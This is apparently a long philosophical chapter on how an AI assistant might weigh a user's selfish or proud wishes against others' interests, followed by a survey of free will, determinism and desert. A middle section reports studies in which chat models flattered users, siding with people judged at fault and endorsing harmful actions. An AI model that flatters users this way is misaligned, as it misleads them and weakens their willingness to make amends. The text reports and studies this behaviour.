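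A machine should care more about what Ana wants help with than about what to call her feeling. It can help her learn the skill that got Ben promoted without deciding whether she would secretly be pleased to see him demoted. It can also value what rivalry produces without giving rivalry itself any weight. If competing with Ben makes Ana better at her job, she, her employer and its customers all benefit, and those benefits count like any other well-being. Her achievement pride also counts as well-being, and it doesn't depend on anyone else doing worse.

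Envy may also be a sign of injustice. Suppose Ben got his promotion because his uncle runs the department. Ana's anger about this looks like envy from outside, but she has a moral complaint, and most philosophers would call her feeling resentment. Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes resentment, so he would apparently discard her complaint along with her spite, which seems a mistake. A program that set Fehr and Schmidt's α to zero would likewise dismiss a moral complaint as envy, because people who turn down a fifth of the money in an ultimatum game are partly protesting against an unfair split.

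It doesn't follow that the machine should give envy weight. Lange and Protasi report that people feel more malicious envy when they think the other person's advantage is undeserved, but add that disliking someone can itself make their success seem undeserved. Ana's complaint is therefore a reason for the machine to look into how Ben got the job. If he got it through nepotism, the unfairness should count as much as it would if Ana had felt no envy.

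A machine that decides which of Ana's wishes should count is not being paternalistic when it is choosing between her and Ben. Paternalism means overriding people for their own good, and the machine's reason for refusing to help Ana is Ben's good. She is still free to enjoy his bad days. The charge of paternalism is much stronger against an adviser who tells Ana that she doesn't really want what she says she wants.

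### What Ana would want on reflection

However, people would disown some of their own wishes. This idea is the basis of Eliezer Yudkowsky's theory of what a very powerful AI should do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew the facts.

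Yudkowsky imagines that Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is that he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become a person who doesn't hate. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition, so killing Steve for him wouldn't help him. He argues that the AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought better and were more like the people they wish they were, and only where those wishes largely agree.

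Yudkowsky's approach would often give the same result for Ana as Harsanyi's exclusion. She might say she is keeping quiet to spare the team embarrassment when she actually enjoys seeing Ben under suspicion. If she would be ashamed of that enjoyment on reflection, the machine should ignore it. The theories differ about a person who reflects and still approves of her rivalry. Harsanyi would exclude her wish anyway, whereas Yudkowsky would keep it in her volition. He would presumably also have to keep the wishes of a sadist who reflected fully and felt no regret.

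Such a sadist would still be unlikely to get his way, because his victims' wishes count too. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to require much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. A strong and settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might block a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so this isn't simple majority voting. But this requirement protects Ben only if enough people would object to what happens to him, while Harsanyi's rule doesn't depend on how many would object.

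The theory also requires far more knowledge than anyone has. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that might have a complete readout of a person's brain, and such an AI could presumably separate Ana's C from her k. An assistant that knows her only from a few conversations could easily invent a nobler version of Ana and obey that version instead of the real one.

Yudkowsky warned that someone helping a friend shouldn't extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree with, because people are bad at this and too fond of interfering in other people's lives to do them good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky wanted different precautions for a superintelligence, but his rule for friends suits a chat assistant well. The assistant can ask Ana whether she would be comfortable if Ben found out why she kept quiet. It should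 accept her answer about what she wants, though it doesn't have to help her get it.

### From self-interest to morality

David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest alone, without correcting anyone's wishes. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked what rules rational people would accept if they took no interest in one another's interests. This amounts to setting C, E and P to zero. He wanted rules that even someone who cared about nobody would have reason to follow, though he didn't think caring about people was bad.

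Suppose Ana and Ben are equally likely to make the next error, and whoever makes it faces Ana's choice. If both always hide their errors, each gets 10 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 7. If both always report, each gets 7 half the time and 9 the other half, an average of 8. Two entirely selfish people should therefore agree to report.

The problem arises when Ana makes an error and can gain 3 points by breaking the agreement. Gauthier answered that she should consider what kind of person it is best for her to be. If Ben keeps the agreement and she secretly doesn't, she averages 9.5. But if Ben can tell she isn't sincere, he won't make the agreement and she averages 7. If he would detect her insincerity more than 60 per cent of the time, she does better by being honest.

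Pride makes honesty harder to sustain, because cheating also puts Ana ahead of Ben. With E and P at 0.1 each and no concern for him, she should be honest only if he would see through her at least 70 per cent of the time. Pride doesn't give either of them a reason to refuse the agreement, though, because they do equally well on average whether they both report or both hide.

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson tested Gauthier's idea on programs. They played games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Danielson let the programs inspect one another's code to check whether their partners would cooperate. Programs that cooperated only with other cooperators did well. But a program that Danielson called a reciprocal cooperator could do better. It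 cooperated only when this was necessary to get the other player's cooperation, and it exploited any program that cooperated unconditionally.

The contractarian argument gives Ana a reason to be honest with people who can see through her and refuse to deal with her, but not with people who are naive or powerless. By that standard, Ben deserves no consideration from her if he trusts everyone. Yet most people think she should be most careful not to harm the naive and powerless.

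The argument is stronger for a chat assistant than for Ana. If she and Ben both use the assistant, it will presumably give them the same advice. If they follow that advice, being told to report errors is worth 8 points on average to each of them, and being told to hide errors is worth 7. So even an assistant that cared only about its users would have reason to favour honesty, provided its users are as likely to be in Ben's position as in Ana's.

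### What developers tell their assistants to do

The companies that make chat assistants have had to choose a policy on selfish and proud wishes, and two of them publish theirs. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic trains Claude on it. Claude is meant to care about a user's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wishes, and to respect her right to make decisions about her own life. It should encourage her to rely on it only in ways that she would endorse on reflection, which is a modest version of Yudkowsky's test. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. A good human adviser would treat Ben in roughly the same way.

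The constitution also rules out flattery. Claude should tell the truth diplomatically without sacrificing it to diplomacy, and giving vague answers to placate people counts as cowardice. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Amanda Askell, one of the constitution's two lead authors, described telling people hard truths as a way of caring for them, and said that people like others to look out for them "without being paternalistic".

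The first principle of OpenAI's equivalent document, the *Model Spec* (October 2025), was to maximise helpfulness and freedom for users. A year later, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Those affected include Ben, although he typed nothing.

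Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes two provisions of OpenAI's ethics manual for ChatGPT. A user can ask the model to take a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it thinks she wants to hear it. When it helps her compare job offers, it may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as regular hours, if it states those assumptions and lets her correct them. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain preferences, including Ana's. OpenAI concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the manual.

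Neither company sets a fixed ratio for weighing the user's interests against other people's, so an assistant has to weigh Ana's 3 points against Ben's 5 case by case. Worked examples could help, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new ones several considerations support the same answer, so they don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict.

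### Flattery and the wish to be in the right

People also want to hear that they have done nothing wrong. An assistant that tells them so whenever they ask gives a proud wish a lot of weight, whether or not its developers intended that.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often assistants endorse users' actions and how this affects people. The 11 models they tested, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of actions in a set of harmful ones, such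 as lying about having sent documents on time. These percentages leave out replies that took no clear position.

Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States tested the effects. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with an AI model over eight turns.

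| Effect of an endorsing reply, compared with a disapproving one | Imagined quarrel, experiment 1 | Imagined quarrel, experiment 2 | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where people presumably had firmer opinions. On a seven-point scale, the flattering model raised people's belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by about half a point. Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel, and 75 per cent of those who had received disapproving replies from a model apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsing ones.

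Making the reply warmer or more machine-like didn't change its effect on these judgements. Telling people that a human had written it didn't either, though they trusted it more. The endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain their effect. In Ana's case, such a reply might discuss her stress and good intentions at length without mentioning Ben.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. A disapproving assistant may have made some people more apologetic than if they had consulted nobody. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one conversation, so they don't show whether anyone's quarrel lasted longer as a result. An article from the United Nations University quotes Dan Jurafsky,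 the senior author, saying that flattery makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The results support the claim about dogmatism better than the one about self-centredness, which the researchers didn't measure directly.

Participants rated answers from the model that flattered them 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it objective or fair. Developers who train a model on users' ratings will therefore tend to make it more flattering, even if their published principles forbid flattery.

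Some newer figures look better, although they come from a developer grading its own model. Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), reports that an automatic classifier found flattery or undue agreement in 9 per cent of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure rose to 25 per cent when people asked about their relationships, where Claude usually hasn't heard the other person's side.

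## Is free will compatible with determinism?

An assistant that doesn't flatter Ana will sometimes have to tell her that she did wrong, but saying that she deserves to suffer for it would be a much stronger claim. Most philosophers think that nobody deserves blame without free will, and they disagree about whether anyone could have free will if the past and the laws of nature fixed everything people do.

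Compatibilists think that people could have free will in a deterministic world, and incompatibilists disagree. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, are incompatibilists who believe that people have free will and that determinism must therefore be false. Free will sceptics believe that nobody has the kind of free will that would make them deserve blame or praise.

Physics hasn't settled whether determinism is true. The standard interpretation of quantum mechanics leaves some events to chance, but other interpretations don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ted Honderich's view that chance among particles could leave ordinary choices as determined as ever. Compatibilists don't have to believe in determinism, because they claim only that it wouldn't take away people's free will.

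### The consequence argument

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *Metaphysics*, compares decisions to forks in a road. To have free will is to be able, at least sometimes, to take more than one of them. His consequence argument, published in its best-known form in 1983, aims to show that determinism would leave only one fork open. Suppose that determinism is true and that Ana hides her error. The argument then has four premises:

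1. The state of the world long before Ana was born, together with the laws of nature, entails that she hides the error.
2. Nobody has, or ever had, any choice about that past state.
3. Nobody has, or ever had, any choice about the laws of nature.
4. If nobody has a choice about one fact, and nobody has a choice about whether it leads to a second fact, then nobody has a choice about the second fact.

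It follows that nobody, including Ana, had any choice about whether she hid the error.

The first premise is just what determinism means here, and the next two are hard to deny. The fourth is a rule of inference that van Inwagen calls Beta. To state the argument exactly, write Np for "p is true, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether p", and □p for "p is logically necessary". Let H be the past state, L the laws and P the fact that Ana hides the error. A second rule, Alpha, allows us to infer Np from □p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives these steps:

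1. □((H and L) → P), from determinism
2. □(H → (L → P)), from 1 by ordinary logic
3. N(H → (L → P)), from 2 by Alpha
4. NH, because nobody can choose the past
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Beta
6. NL, because nobody can choose the laws
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta

Beta turned out to be invalid. In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson imagined a fair coin that nobody tosses, though somebody could have. Nobody has a choice about whether the coin fails to land heads, or about whether it fails to land tails, because nobody can make a fair coin land on a particular side. Beta then implies that nobody has a choice about whether the coin lands neither heads nor tails. But somebody did have that choice, since she could have tossed it.

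Van Inwagen accepted this and changed the definition, so that a fact is out of everyone's hands if nobody can, or ever could, do anything such that the fact might then be false. Somebody could have tossed the coin, and it might then have landed heads, so the example no longer works. *How to Make Beta Better* uses a formal logic for statements about what would have happened to argue that the new version is valid. Compatibilists therefore can't rely on the coin and have to explain what they mean when they say Ana could have done something else.

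### Could Ana have reported the error?

Traditional compatibilists say that Ana could have reported the error because she would have done so if she had tried. That can be true in a deterministic world, where people's efforts still make a difference to what happens. But nobody could change the past or the laws of nature by trying. On this definition, the consequence argument has true premises and a false conclusion, so its rule of inference must be wrong.

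However, the definition counts some helpless people as able to act. Suppose Ana is so terrified of confessing that she can't bring herself to try. She would have reported the error if she had tried, but it seems wrong to say that she could have reported it. Many compatibilists have given up the simple definition for reasons like this, though some still defend more elaborate versions. *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'* (Sekatskaya and Schurz, 2021) defends one that also requires a free action to fit the agent's personality.

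Other compatibilists appeal to general abilities. A driver stranded without a car can still drive, in the sense that he still has the skill. By that standard Ana could have reported her error, since she knew how to and nothing was wrong with her. Incompatibilists reply that the stranded driver can't drive anywhere today. They ask whether Ana could have reported the error in exactly the circumstances she was in, and under determinism those circumstances could only lead her to hide it.

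David Lewis gave a more ambitious reply in 1981. If determinism is true and Ana had reported the error, then either the past or the laws would have been at least slightly different. An incompatibilist may say that this gives Ana an absurd power over the past or the laws. Lewis answered that two claims are easy to confuse here:

- Ana was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the past or the laws would have been different.
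- Ana was able to do something that would have caused the past or the laws to be different.

The second claim is absurd, but a compatibilist needs only the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, whether or not determinism is true, people can use their abilities only when conditions outside their control allow it.

Lewis's reply prevents the consequence argument from being a proof, but it doesn't establish that Ana was able to report. The first claim still sounds odd because most people would say they are able to do only what the past and the laws of nature allow. Beebee, in *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, defends Lewis against one of van Inwagen's objections but thinks Lewis's view of laws can't rule out an ability to perform miracles. She argues that Lewis needs a broadly conditional account of ability, which incompatibilists tend to reject.

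Lewis was working on such an account before he died in 2001. According to Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle, he proposed in his notes that someone is able to do something if and only if there is no obstacle to her doing it, where an obstacle is something that robustly prevents it. A terror of confessing might be an obstacle for Ana, but an ordinary wish to protect her job presumably would not be.

### Does blame require an alternative?

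Whether Ana could have reported may not affect whether she is to blame. Philosophers on both sides used to assume that people are not morally responsible for anything they could not have avoided. Frankfurt (1969) argued in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* that this principle is false.

In a version of his example with Ana in the man's place, someone called Black wants her to hide the error. He is an excellent judge of what people are about to decide, and if he sees that she is going to report it, he will use hypnosis or manipulate her brain to make her hide it. He never has to intervene, because Ana hides the error for her own reasons, just as she would have done if Black had not existed. She had no alternative, but it would be strange to excuse her because of Black, since he did nothing.

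Frankfurt argued that circumstances can make an act unavoidable without helping to bring it about. People accept "I couldn't help it" as an excuse because they assume it explains the act. He therefore proposed a different principle, that a person is not responsible for what she did if she did it only because she could not have done otherwise.

The main objection, from Robert Kane, David Widerker and others, concerns how Black knows what Ana will decide. Frankfurt suggests that he might notice a twitch in her face. If the twitch guarantees that she will decide to hide the error, then an earlier event has determined her decision, and a libertarian won't agree that she is responsible. If it doesn't guarantee this, she can still decide to report the error after the twitch appears, so she has an alternative.

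The sceptic Derk Pereboom designed an example to avoid this dilemma. In a version of it, Ana can decide to report the error only if she first thinks vividly about Ben losing his job. That thought might occur to her at any moment, and it wouldn't guarantee that she reported the error. But a device in her brain would detect the thought and make her decide to hide the error. The thought never occurs to her, so the device does nothing, and she decides on her own to hide the error. Nothing determined her decision, and she seems blameworthy even though she could not have decided to report the error.

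Ana could still have had the thought about Ben. Some philosophers think a small alternative like this is enough to save the old principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) calls it a "flicker of freedom". Frankfurt's defenders reply that the thought would only have triggered the device, so it's hard to see how being able to have it could make Ana blameworthy.

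Even a perfect Frankfurt example would not show that determinism is compatible with responsibility. In *Responsibility and Control* (1982), John Martin Fischer explained how an incompatibilist could agree with Frankfurt. Black never intervenes, whereas determinism would apply to everything Ana actually thinks and does.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza later developed a positive account of responsibility, in which a person can be responsible for an act if the process that produced it was responsive to reasons. Ana believed that hiding the error gave Ben a 0.30 chance of dismissal. If she would have reported it had she put the chance at 0.90, her deliberation was at least somewhat responsive to his interests. Deliberation can be responsive in this way in a deterministic world, and a machine could look for evidence that it was.

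### Resentment and excuses

P. F. Strawson thought that philosophers should have started by asking what people are doing when they hold each other responsible. His answer, in the 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, was that they are responding to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show them. Ben might resent Ana for risking his job, or be grateful to a colleague who warned him.

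People stop resenting someone for two kinds of reasons. They may learn that the act didn't show ill will, as Ben would if he found out that Ana had reported the error but her message never arrived. Or they may learn that they can't hold the person to ordinary expectations, because the person is a small child, for example, or has severe delusions. Determinism would not make either of these true of everyone. It doesn't imply that Ana's message went astray or that she was delusional.

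Strawson also thought that people could not entirely give up these attitudes. They can sometimes regard a person purely as someone to manage or treat, but a life spent regarding everyone that way would be lonely and barely human. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that nobody thinks a victim of fraud should wait for physicists to decide whether determinism is true before blaming the con artist.

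Incompatibilists can reply that the reason people don't wait is that they assume determinism is false or never think about it. Strawson is persuasive about what holding someone responsible involves. But even if Ben couldn't stop resenting Ana, that wouldn't show that she deserves it. A man may be unable to stop being jealous even though his wife has been faithful.

### Professor Plum and the neuroscientists

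Pereboom's four-case argument tries to show that determinism would excuse Ana just as manipulation would. In each case, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage. Plum doesn't act on an irresistible desire, he approves of the desires he acts on, and he can often control his selfishness when there are moral reasons to do so. He therefore meets the usual compatibilist conditions for responsibility. The cases differ in what makes him reason selfishly.

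| Case | What determines that Plum reasons selfishly and kills White |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button that alters his brain just before he starts to deliberate |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him rigorously when he was a child |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world |

The argument is that Plum doesn't deserve blame in the first case, and no difference between one case and the next could make him deserve it. So he doesn't deserve blame in the fourth case either, and if determinism is true, neither does anyone else.

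Compatibilists who give a soft-line reply look for a difference between the cases. The first case is the easiest to challenge, because if the neuroscientists press their button whenever they like, Plum may no longer have a settled way of thinking that is his own. The second is harder, because Plum has been selfish all his life. A compatibilist may say that in this case somebody else designed Plum to kill. But Pereboom can replace the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by accident, and it would be surprising if that change made Plum deserve to suffer.

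Michael McKenna has developed a hard-line reply, which accepts that the cases are alike and reverses the argument. It starts with the fourth case, an ordinary man in a deterministic world. He isn't obviously blameless, since that is what the two sides are arguing about. If the first case isn't relevantly different, we should doubt that Plum is blameless there too.

This is consistent, but it has a cost. The hard-liner has to say that Plum may deserve to suffer for a murder that other people designed him to commit, even if his suffering would do no good, and many people find that incredible. The cost is much smaller if all we say is that Plum is dangerous and selfish and should answer for what he did. The argument is therefore much better evidence against basic desert than against responsibility in general. (It also has an obvious application to machines, which really do have designers.)

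### Nobody makes herself

Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, has an argument that would apply even if determinism were false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in ten steps, which come to roughly this:

1. When Ana acts for a reason, what she does depends on what she is like mentally.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what she does, she must therefore be ultimately responsible for what she is like, at least in some respects.
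3. To be responsible for that, she must have consciously chosen to be that way.
4. She could choose only by using values and preferences that she already had.
5. To be responsible for the choice, she must have chosen those values too, by using still earlier ones, and so on without end.

Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is ultimately responsible for anything. People do change themselves. Ana could take a course in professional ethics and become more honest, but whether she wanted to change, and how well she succeeded, would depend on what she was already like.

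The lawyer Clarence Darrow used a simpler version in 1924, when he argued that one of the young murderers he was defending "did not make himself". This excuse would apply equally to everyone, including the judge.

The second step is the easiest to question. Randolph Clarke and Alfred Mele suggest that an action can be up to a person even if her character is not. Ana didn't choose to be someone who worries about her job, but she may still have had a choice about how to respond to that worry. Defenders of the argument doubt that she could be responsible for an act when nothing that contributed to it was up to her.

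By "ultimately responsible", Strawson means responsible in a way that could make it just to punish people with eternal torment in hell. Many people who would deny that Ana is responsible in that sense would still say that she owes Ben an apology. Strawson's argument is very strong against desert on that scale, but to extend it to every sort of blame, he would need to show that all blame requires the same kind of self-creation.

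### Why chance alone doesn't help

If determinism threatens free will, a little chance may seem to remove the threat. Suppose Ana's C is 0.7 and she has no envy or pride. Under the "noisily rational" rule that machines use to interpret behaviour, she reports her error 62 per cent of the time. A machine uses the rule because it has incomplete information about her, but suppose the 62 per cent is a basic fact about the world and nothing determines which option she takes.

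Van Inwagen, who believes in free will, asks us to imagine God rewinding history to just before such a decision and letting it run again. In a thousand replays, Ana would report the error about 620 times and hide it about 380 times. Her character, beliefs and reasons are the same at the start of every replay, so nothing about her explains why she hid the error this time. Hiding it therefore seems to be bad luck, and it's unclear why she would deserve blame.

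Shabo makes a related argument in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*. Suppose a randomising device in Ana's head had made the choice with the same odds. Nobody would call the result an exercise of free will. Libertarians therefore have to explain how an undetermined choice differs from the device's output, and Shabo argues that they can't do this plausibly.

Robert Kane has the best-known answer. He thinks only some decisions need to be undetermined, chiefly those in which people feel torn, and that these decisions help form the character they act from later. Ana wants to be honest and to protect herself. In Kane's view, she is trying to do both, and the two efforts interfere with each other, so the outcome is uncertain. Whichever she does, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for her own reasons.

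Kane compares this to a man who tries to smash a glass table with his arm. Whether the table breaks may be a matter of chance, but if it does, he is still to blame. The man is trying to do only one thing, though, while Ana is supposed to be trying to do two incompatible things at once.

Kane shows that an undetermined choice needn't be like a muscle spasm. If Ana hides the error, she hides it on purpose and for a reason. But nothing she does settles which of her two efforts succeeds. Her reasons also have causes, so it isn't clear that she is the ultimate source of the choice. She seems to have about as much control as she would in a deterministic world, which incompatibilists think isn't enough.

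Other libertarians hold that Ana herself causes her choice, and that no earlier event causes her to do so. Many philosophers doubt that a person, rather than an event in her, can be a cause. Van Inwagen thinks the replays would be just as troubling even if Ana could cause her choice in this way. He believes that free will exists and requires determinism to be false, but he calls free will a mystery.

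Neil Levy argues that luck undermines compatibilism too. A person's character and upbringing are a matter of luck, and so are her mood and the thoughts that occur to her when she decides. She can try to improve her character, but her efforts also depend on luck, and "we cannot undo the effects of luck with more luck". Compatibilists generally reply that responsibility never required control over everything that makes us who we are, which is the same point on which they disagree with Galen Strawson.

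### Does the brain decide first?

Some scientists have tried to bypass this debate by studying the brain. In 1983 Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to flex a finger or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a spot circle a clock face. The participants then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Scalp electrodes detected a slow build-up of brain activity, called the readiness potential, about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but the reported urge came only about 200 milliseconds before it.

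Many people concluded that the brain decides before the person does. Libet himself thought there was still time for a conscious veto.

In 2012 Aaron Schurger and colleagues offered a different explanation. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down. If nothing else prompts a person to move, she may move when the drift happens to cross a threshold. If researchers line up many recordings by the moment of movement and average them, they will see a slow rise beforehand, even if nobody had decided to move when the rise began.

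The movements in Libet's experiment also didn't matter to anyone. In 2019 Uri Maoz and colleagues asked people to choose between charities. The usual readiness potential appeared when the choice didn't affect the donations, but was largely absent when it did. We can therefore infer little from Libet's results about someone like Ana, who might think overnight about whether to report an error.

Libet's results can't show whether determinism is true, since brain activity that usually comes before a movement needn't guarantee that the movement will happen. Compatibilists expect choices to have causes in the brain anyway. They would have more reason to worry if conscious deliberation never affected what people did, but Libet didn't test that.

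### What ordinary people think

Philosophers on both sides claim that common sense supports them, and each side can cite surveys. In studies published in 2005 and 2006, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues told students about a future supercomputer that can deduce everything that will happen from the laws of nature and the current state of the world. Years before Jeremy is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank, and he does. Most students said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will (76 per cent) and that he was blameworthy (83 per cent). In a version where he saves a child instead, 68 per cent said that he acted of his own free will and 88 per cent said that he deserved praise.

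Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got more complicated results in 2007. They described Universe A, where earlier events completely cause everything that happens, and Universe B, where earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. More than 90 per cent of participants thought our universe was more like B. Nichols and Knobe then asked different participants different questions.

| Question | Answered yes |
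|---|---|
| Can anyone in Universe A be fully morally responsible? | 14% |
| Is Bill, who burns his family to death in Universe A, fully morally responsible? | 72% |
| Can a rapist in Universe A be fully morally responsible? | 64% |
| Can a tax cheat in Universe A be fully morally responsible? | 23% |
| Can a rapist in Universe B be fully morally responsible? | 95% |
| Can a tax cheat in Universe B be fully morally responsible? | 89% |

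Nichols and Knobe thought the most likely explanation was that shocking crimes provoke an emotional reaction that distorts people's judgement. If so, the abstract answer is a better guide to what people really believe. But people may judge responsibility better when they have a particular person to think about. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Adam Feltz and Florian Cova found that emotion had only a small effect.

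Participants may also misunderstand determinism. In 2010 Nahmias and Dylan Murray found that people who thought determinism ruled out responsibility also tended to think that what people want and decide in a deterministic universe has no effect on what they do. Determinism doesn't imply that. If Ana hides the error in a deterministic world, she still does so because she decided to. David Rose and Nichols replied that people may first conclude that nobody in such a universe really makes decisions, and infer from this that decisions have no effect.

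These surveys measure what people believe about free will, and the majority could be wrong. A machine trained on human verdicts could also learn their inconsistencies. A program that copied the answers in the table would hold a rapist responsible and excuse a tax cheat, although determinism applies equally to both. Ana's case is much more like the tax cheat's, so the program might excuse her simply because her offence isn't very shocking.

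### Which judgements depend on the answer

A moral reasoning system can judge Ana without resolving this debate, because most of the judgments it might make about her don't depend on basic desert.

| Judgement about Ana | Needs basic desert? | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| She knowingly put Ben at risk to protect herself | No | Her beliefs and motives |
| The choice reflects how little weight she gave him | No | The connection between the act and her character |
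| She should explain herself to Ben | No | His right to ask for her reasons |
| She should apologise and help to repair the damage | No | Ben's loss and their future relationship |
| The firm should make this less likely to happen again | No | The protection of other people |
| She deserves to suffer, even if it would help nobody | Yes | Only what she did and what she understood |

Sceptics such as Pereboom accept everything in the table except the last row, basic desert. Ben's resentment requires basic desert if it includes the thought that Ana deserves to suffer, but he can protest about what she did without thinking that. Punishing her simply because she deserves it also requires basic desert, and sceptics have proposed ways to deal with crime without it.

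It is less certain that the machine can say Ana ought to have reported the error. Many philosophers hold that a person ought to do something only if they can do it. If they are right, determinism is true and the consequence argument is sound, then Ana could not have reported the error, so it's false that she ought to have. The machine can avoid this difficulty by saying that reporting would have been better, since its total was 16 points against 14, and by advising the next person in her position to report. Advice can change what people do even if determinism is true.

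The machine should also not treat determinism as an excuse for Ana in particular. If determinism is an excuse, it applies to everyone, so it can't make her less blameworthy than a colleague who did the same thing for the same reasons. Panic, pressure from a manager or a mistaken belief about the risk to Ben could make her less blameworthy, and the machine can look for evidence of each.

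## What becomes of desert and blame if nobody has free will?

People who accept determinism don't have to give up desert. A compatibilist can believe that the past and the laws of nature fixed Ana's choice and still think she deserves blame for it, because she understood the risk to Ben and was able to respond to reasons. Free will sceptics do give up basic desert, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, very few philosophers today defend hard determinism, the view that determinism is true and leaves nobody with free will. Pereboom is instead a hard incompatibilist, which means he thinks that determinism and chance would each rule out the free will that basic desert requires.

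| View | Is determinism true? | Can anyone deserve blame in the basic sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | It may be | Usually yes, though some compatibilists have no use for basic desert |
| Libertarianism | No | Yes |
| Hard determinism | Yes | No |
| Hard incompatibilism | It makes no difference | No |

A programmer who builds determinism into a machine's assumptions has therefore not decided how it should treat desert.

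### What a sceptic can still say to Ana

Van Inwagen once complained about a philosopher who had written a paper denying moral responsibility. When somebody stole the philosopher's books, he said, "That was a shoddy thing to do!" Van Inwagen thought nobody could consistently call an act shoddy and deny that the person who did it was responsible for it.

Sceptics reply that judging an act is different from judging what someone deserves. If a degenerative brain disease turned a man into a serial killer, he might not be blameworthy, but his murders would still be bad. We need only some way of telling good acts from bad ones to say this, such as the harm they do. A sceptic can therefore tell Ana that hiding the error was wrong, or at least worse than reporting it.

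The word "ought" is harder to keep if it applies only to what people can do. Pereboom uses it as a recommendation for the future. He can tell Ana that she ought to report her errors as long as he doesn't know that she will be unable to bring herself to. Bruce Waller, another sceptic, rejects the principle that "ought" implies "can". Several experiments suggest that ordinary people reject it too. They say that someone ought to do a thing she can't do, though they blame her much less for failing.

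Resentment, indignation and guilt are also at risk, because they all seem to include the thought that somebody deserves blame. Pereboom would replace the first two with disappointment, sorrow, concern and a resolve to change things, which he thinks convey as much to the wrongdoer and do less damage. Instead of guilt, Ana could feel deep sorrow about what she did to Ben and set out to change, without thinking that she deserves to suffer. Gratitude mostly survives, since people can be thankful to a small child without thinking that the child deserves credit.

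Sceptics ask Ben not to treat his anger as a reason to hurt Ana. They don't ask him to stop feeling angry, which he may be unable to do. Disappointment may not do everything that anger does, though. By getting angry, Ben warns Ana that he may not put up with this again. A colleague who only ever expressed sorrow could be easy to exploit, although much depends on how firm his "resolve" is.

### Blame that looks ahead

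Pereboom would keep forward-looking blame. Suppose Ben finds out what Ana did. He can ask her to explain herself and, if her reasons are poor, to consider what the choice reveals about her. Then he can ask for an apology or a change in how she works. His aims are to protect himself and others, to repair their relationship and to help her become a better colleague. He has a right to confront her because people she has harmed or threatened have a right to protect themselves.

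This kind of blame works by giving Ana reasons. If the firm quietly cut her pay every time she hid something, it might get the same behaviour from her, but it would not be blaming her in Pereboom's sense.

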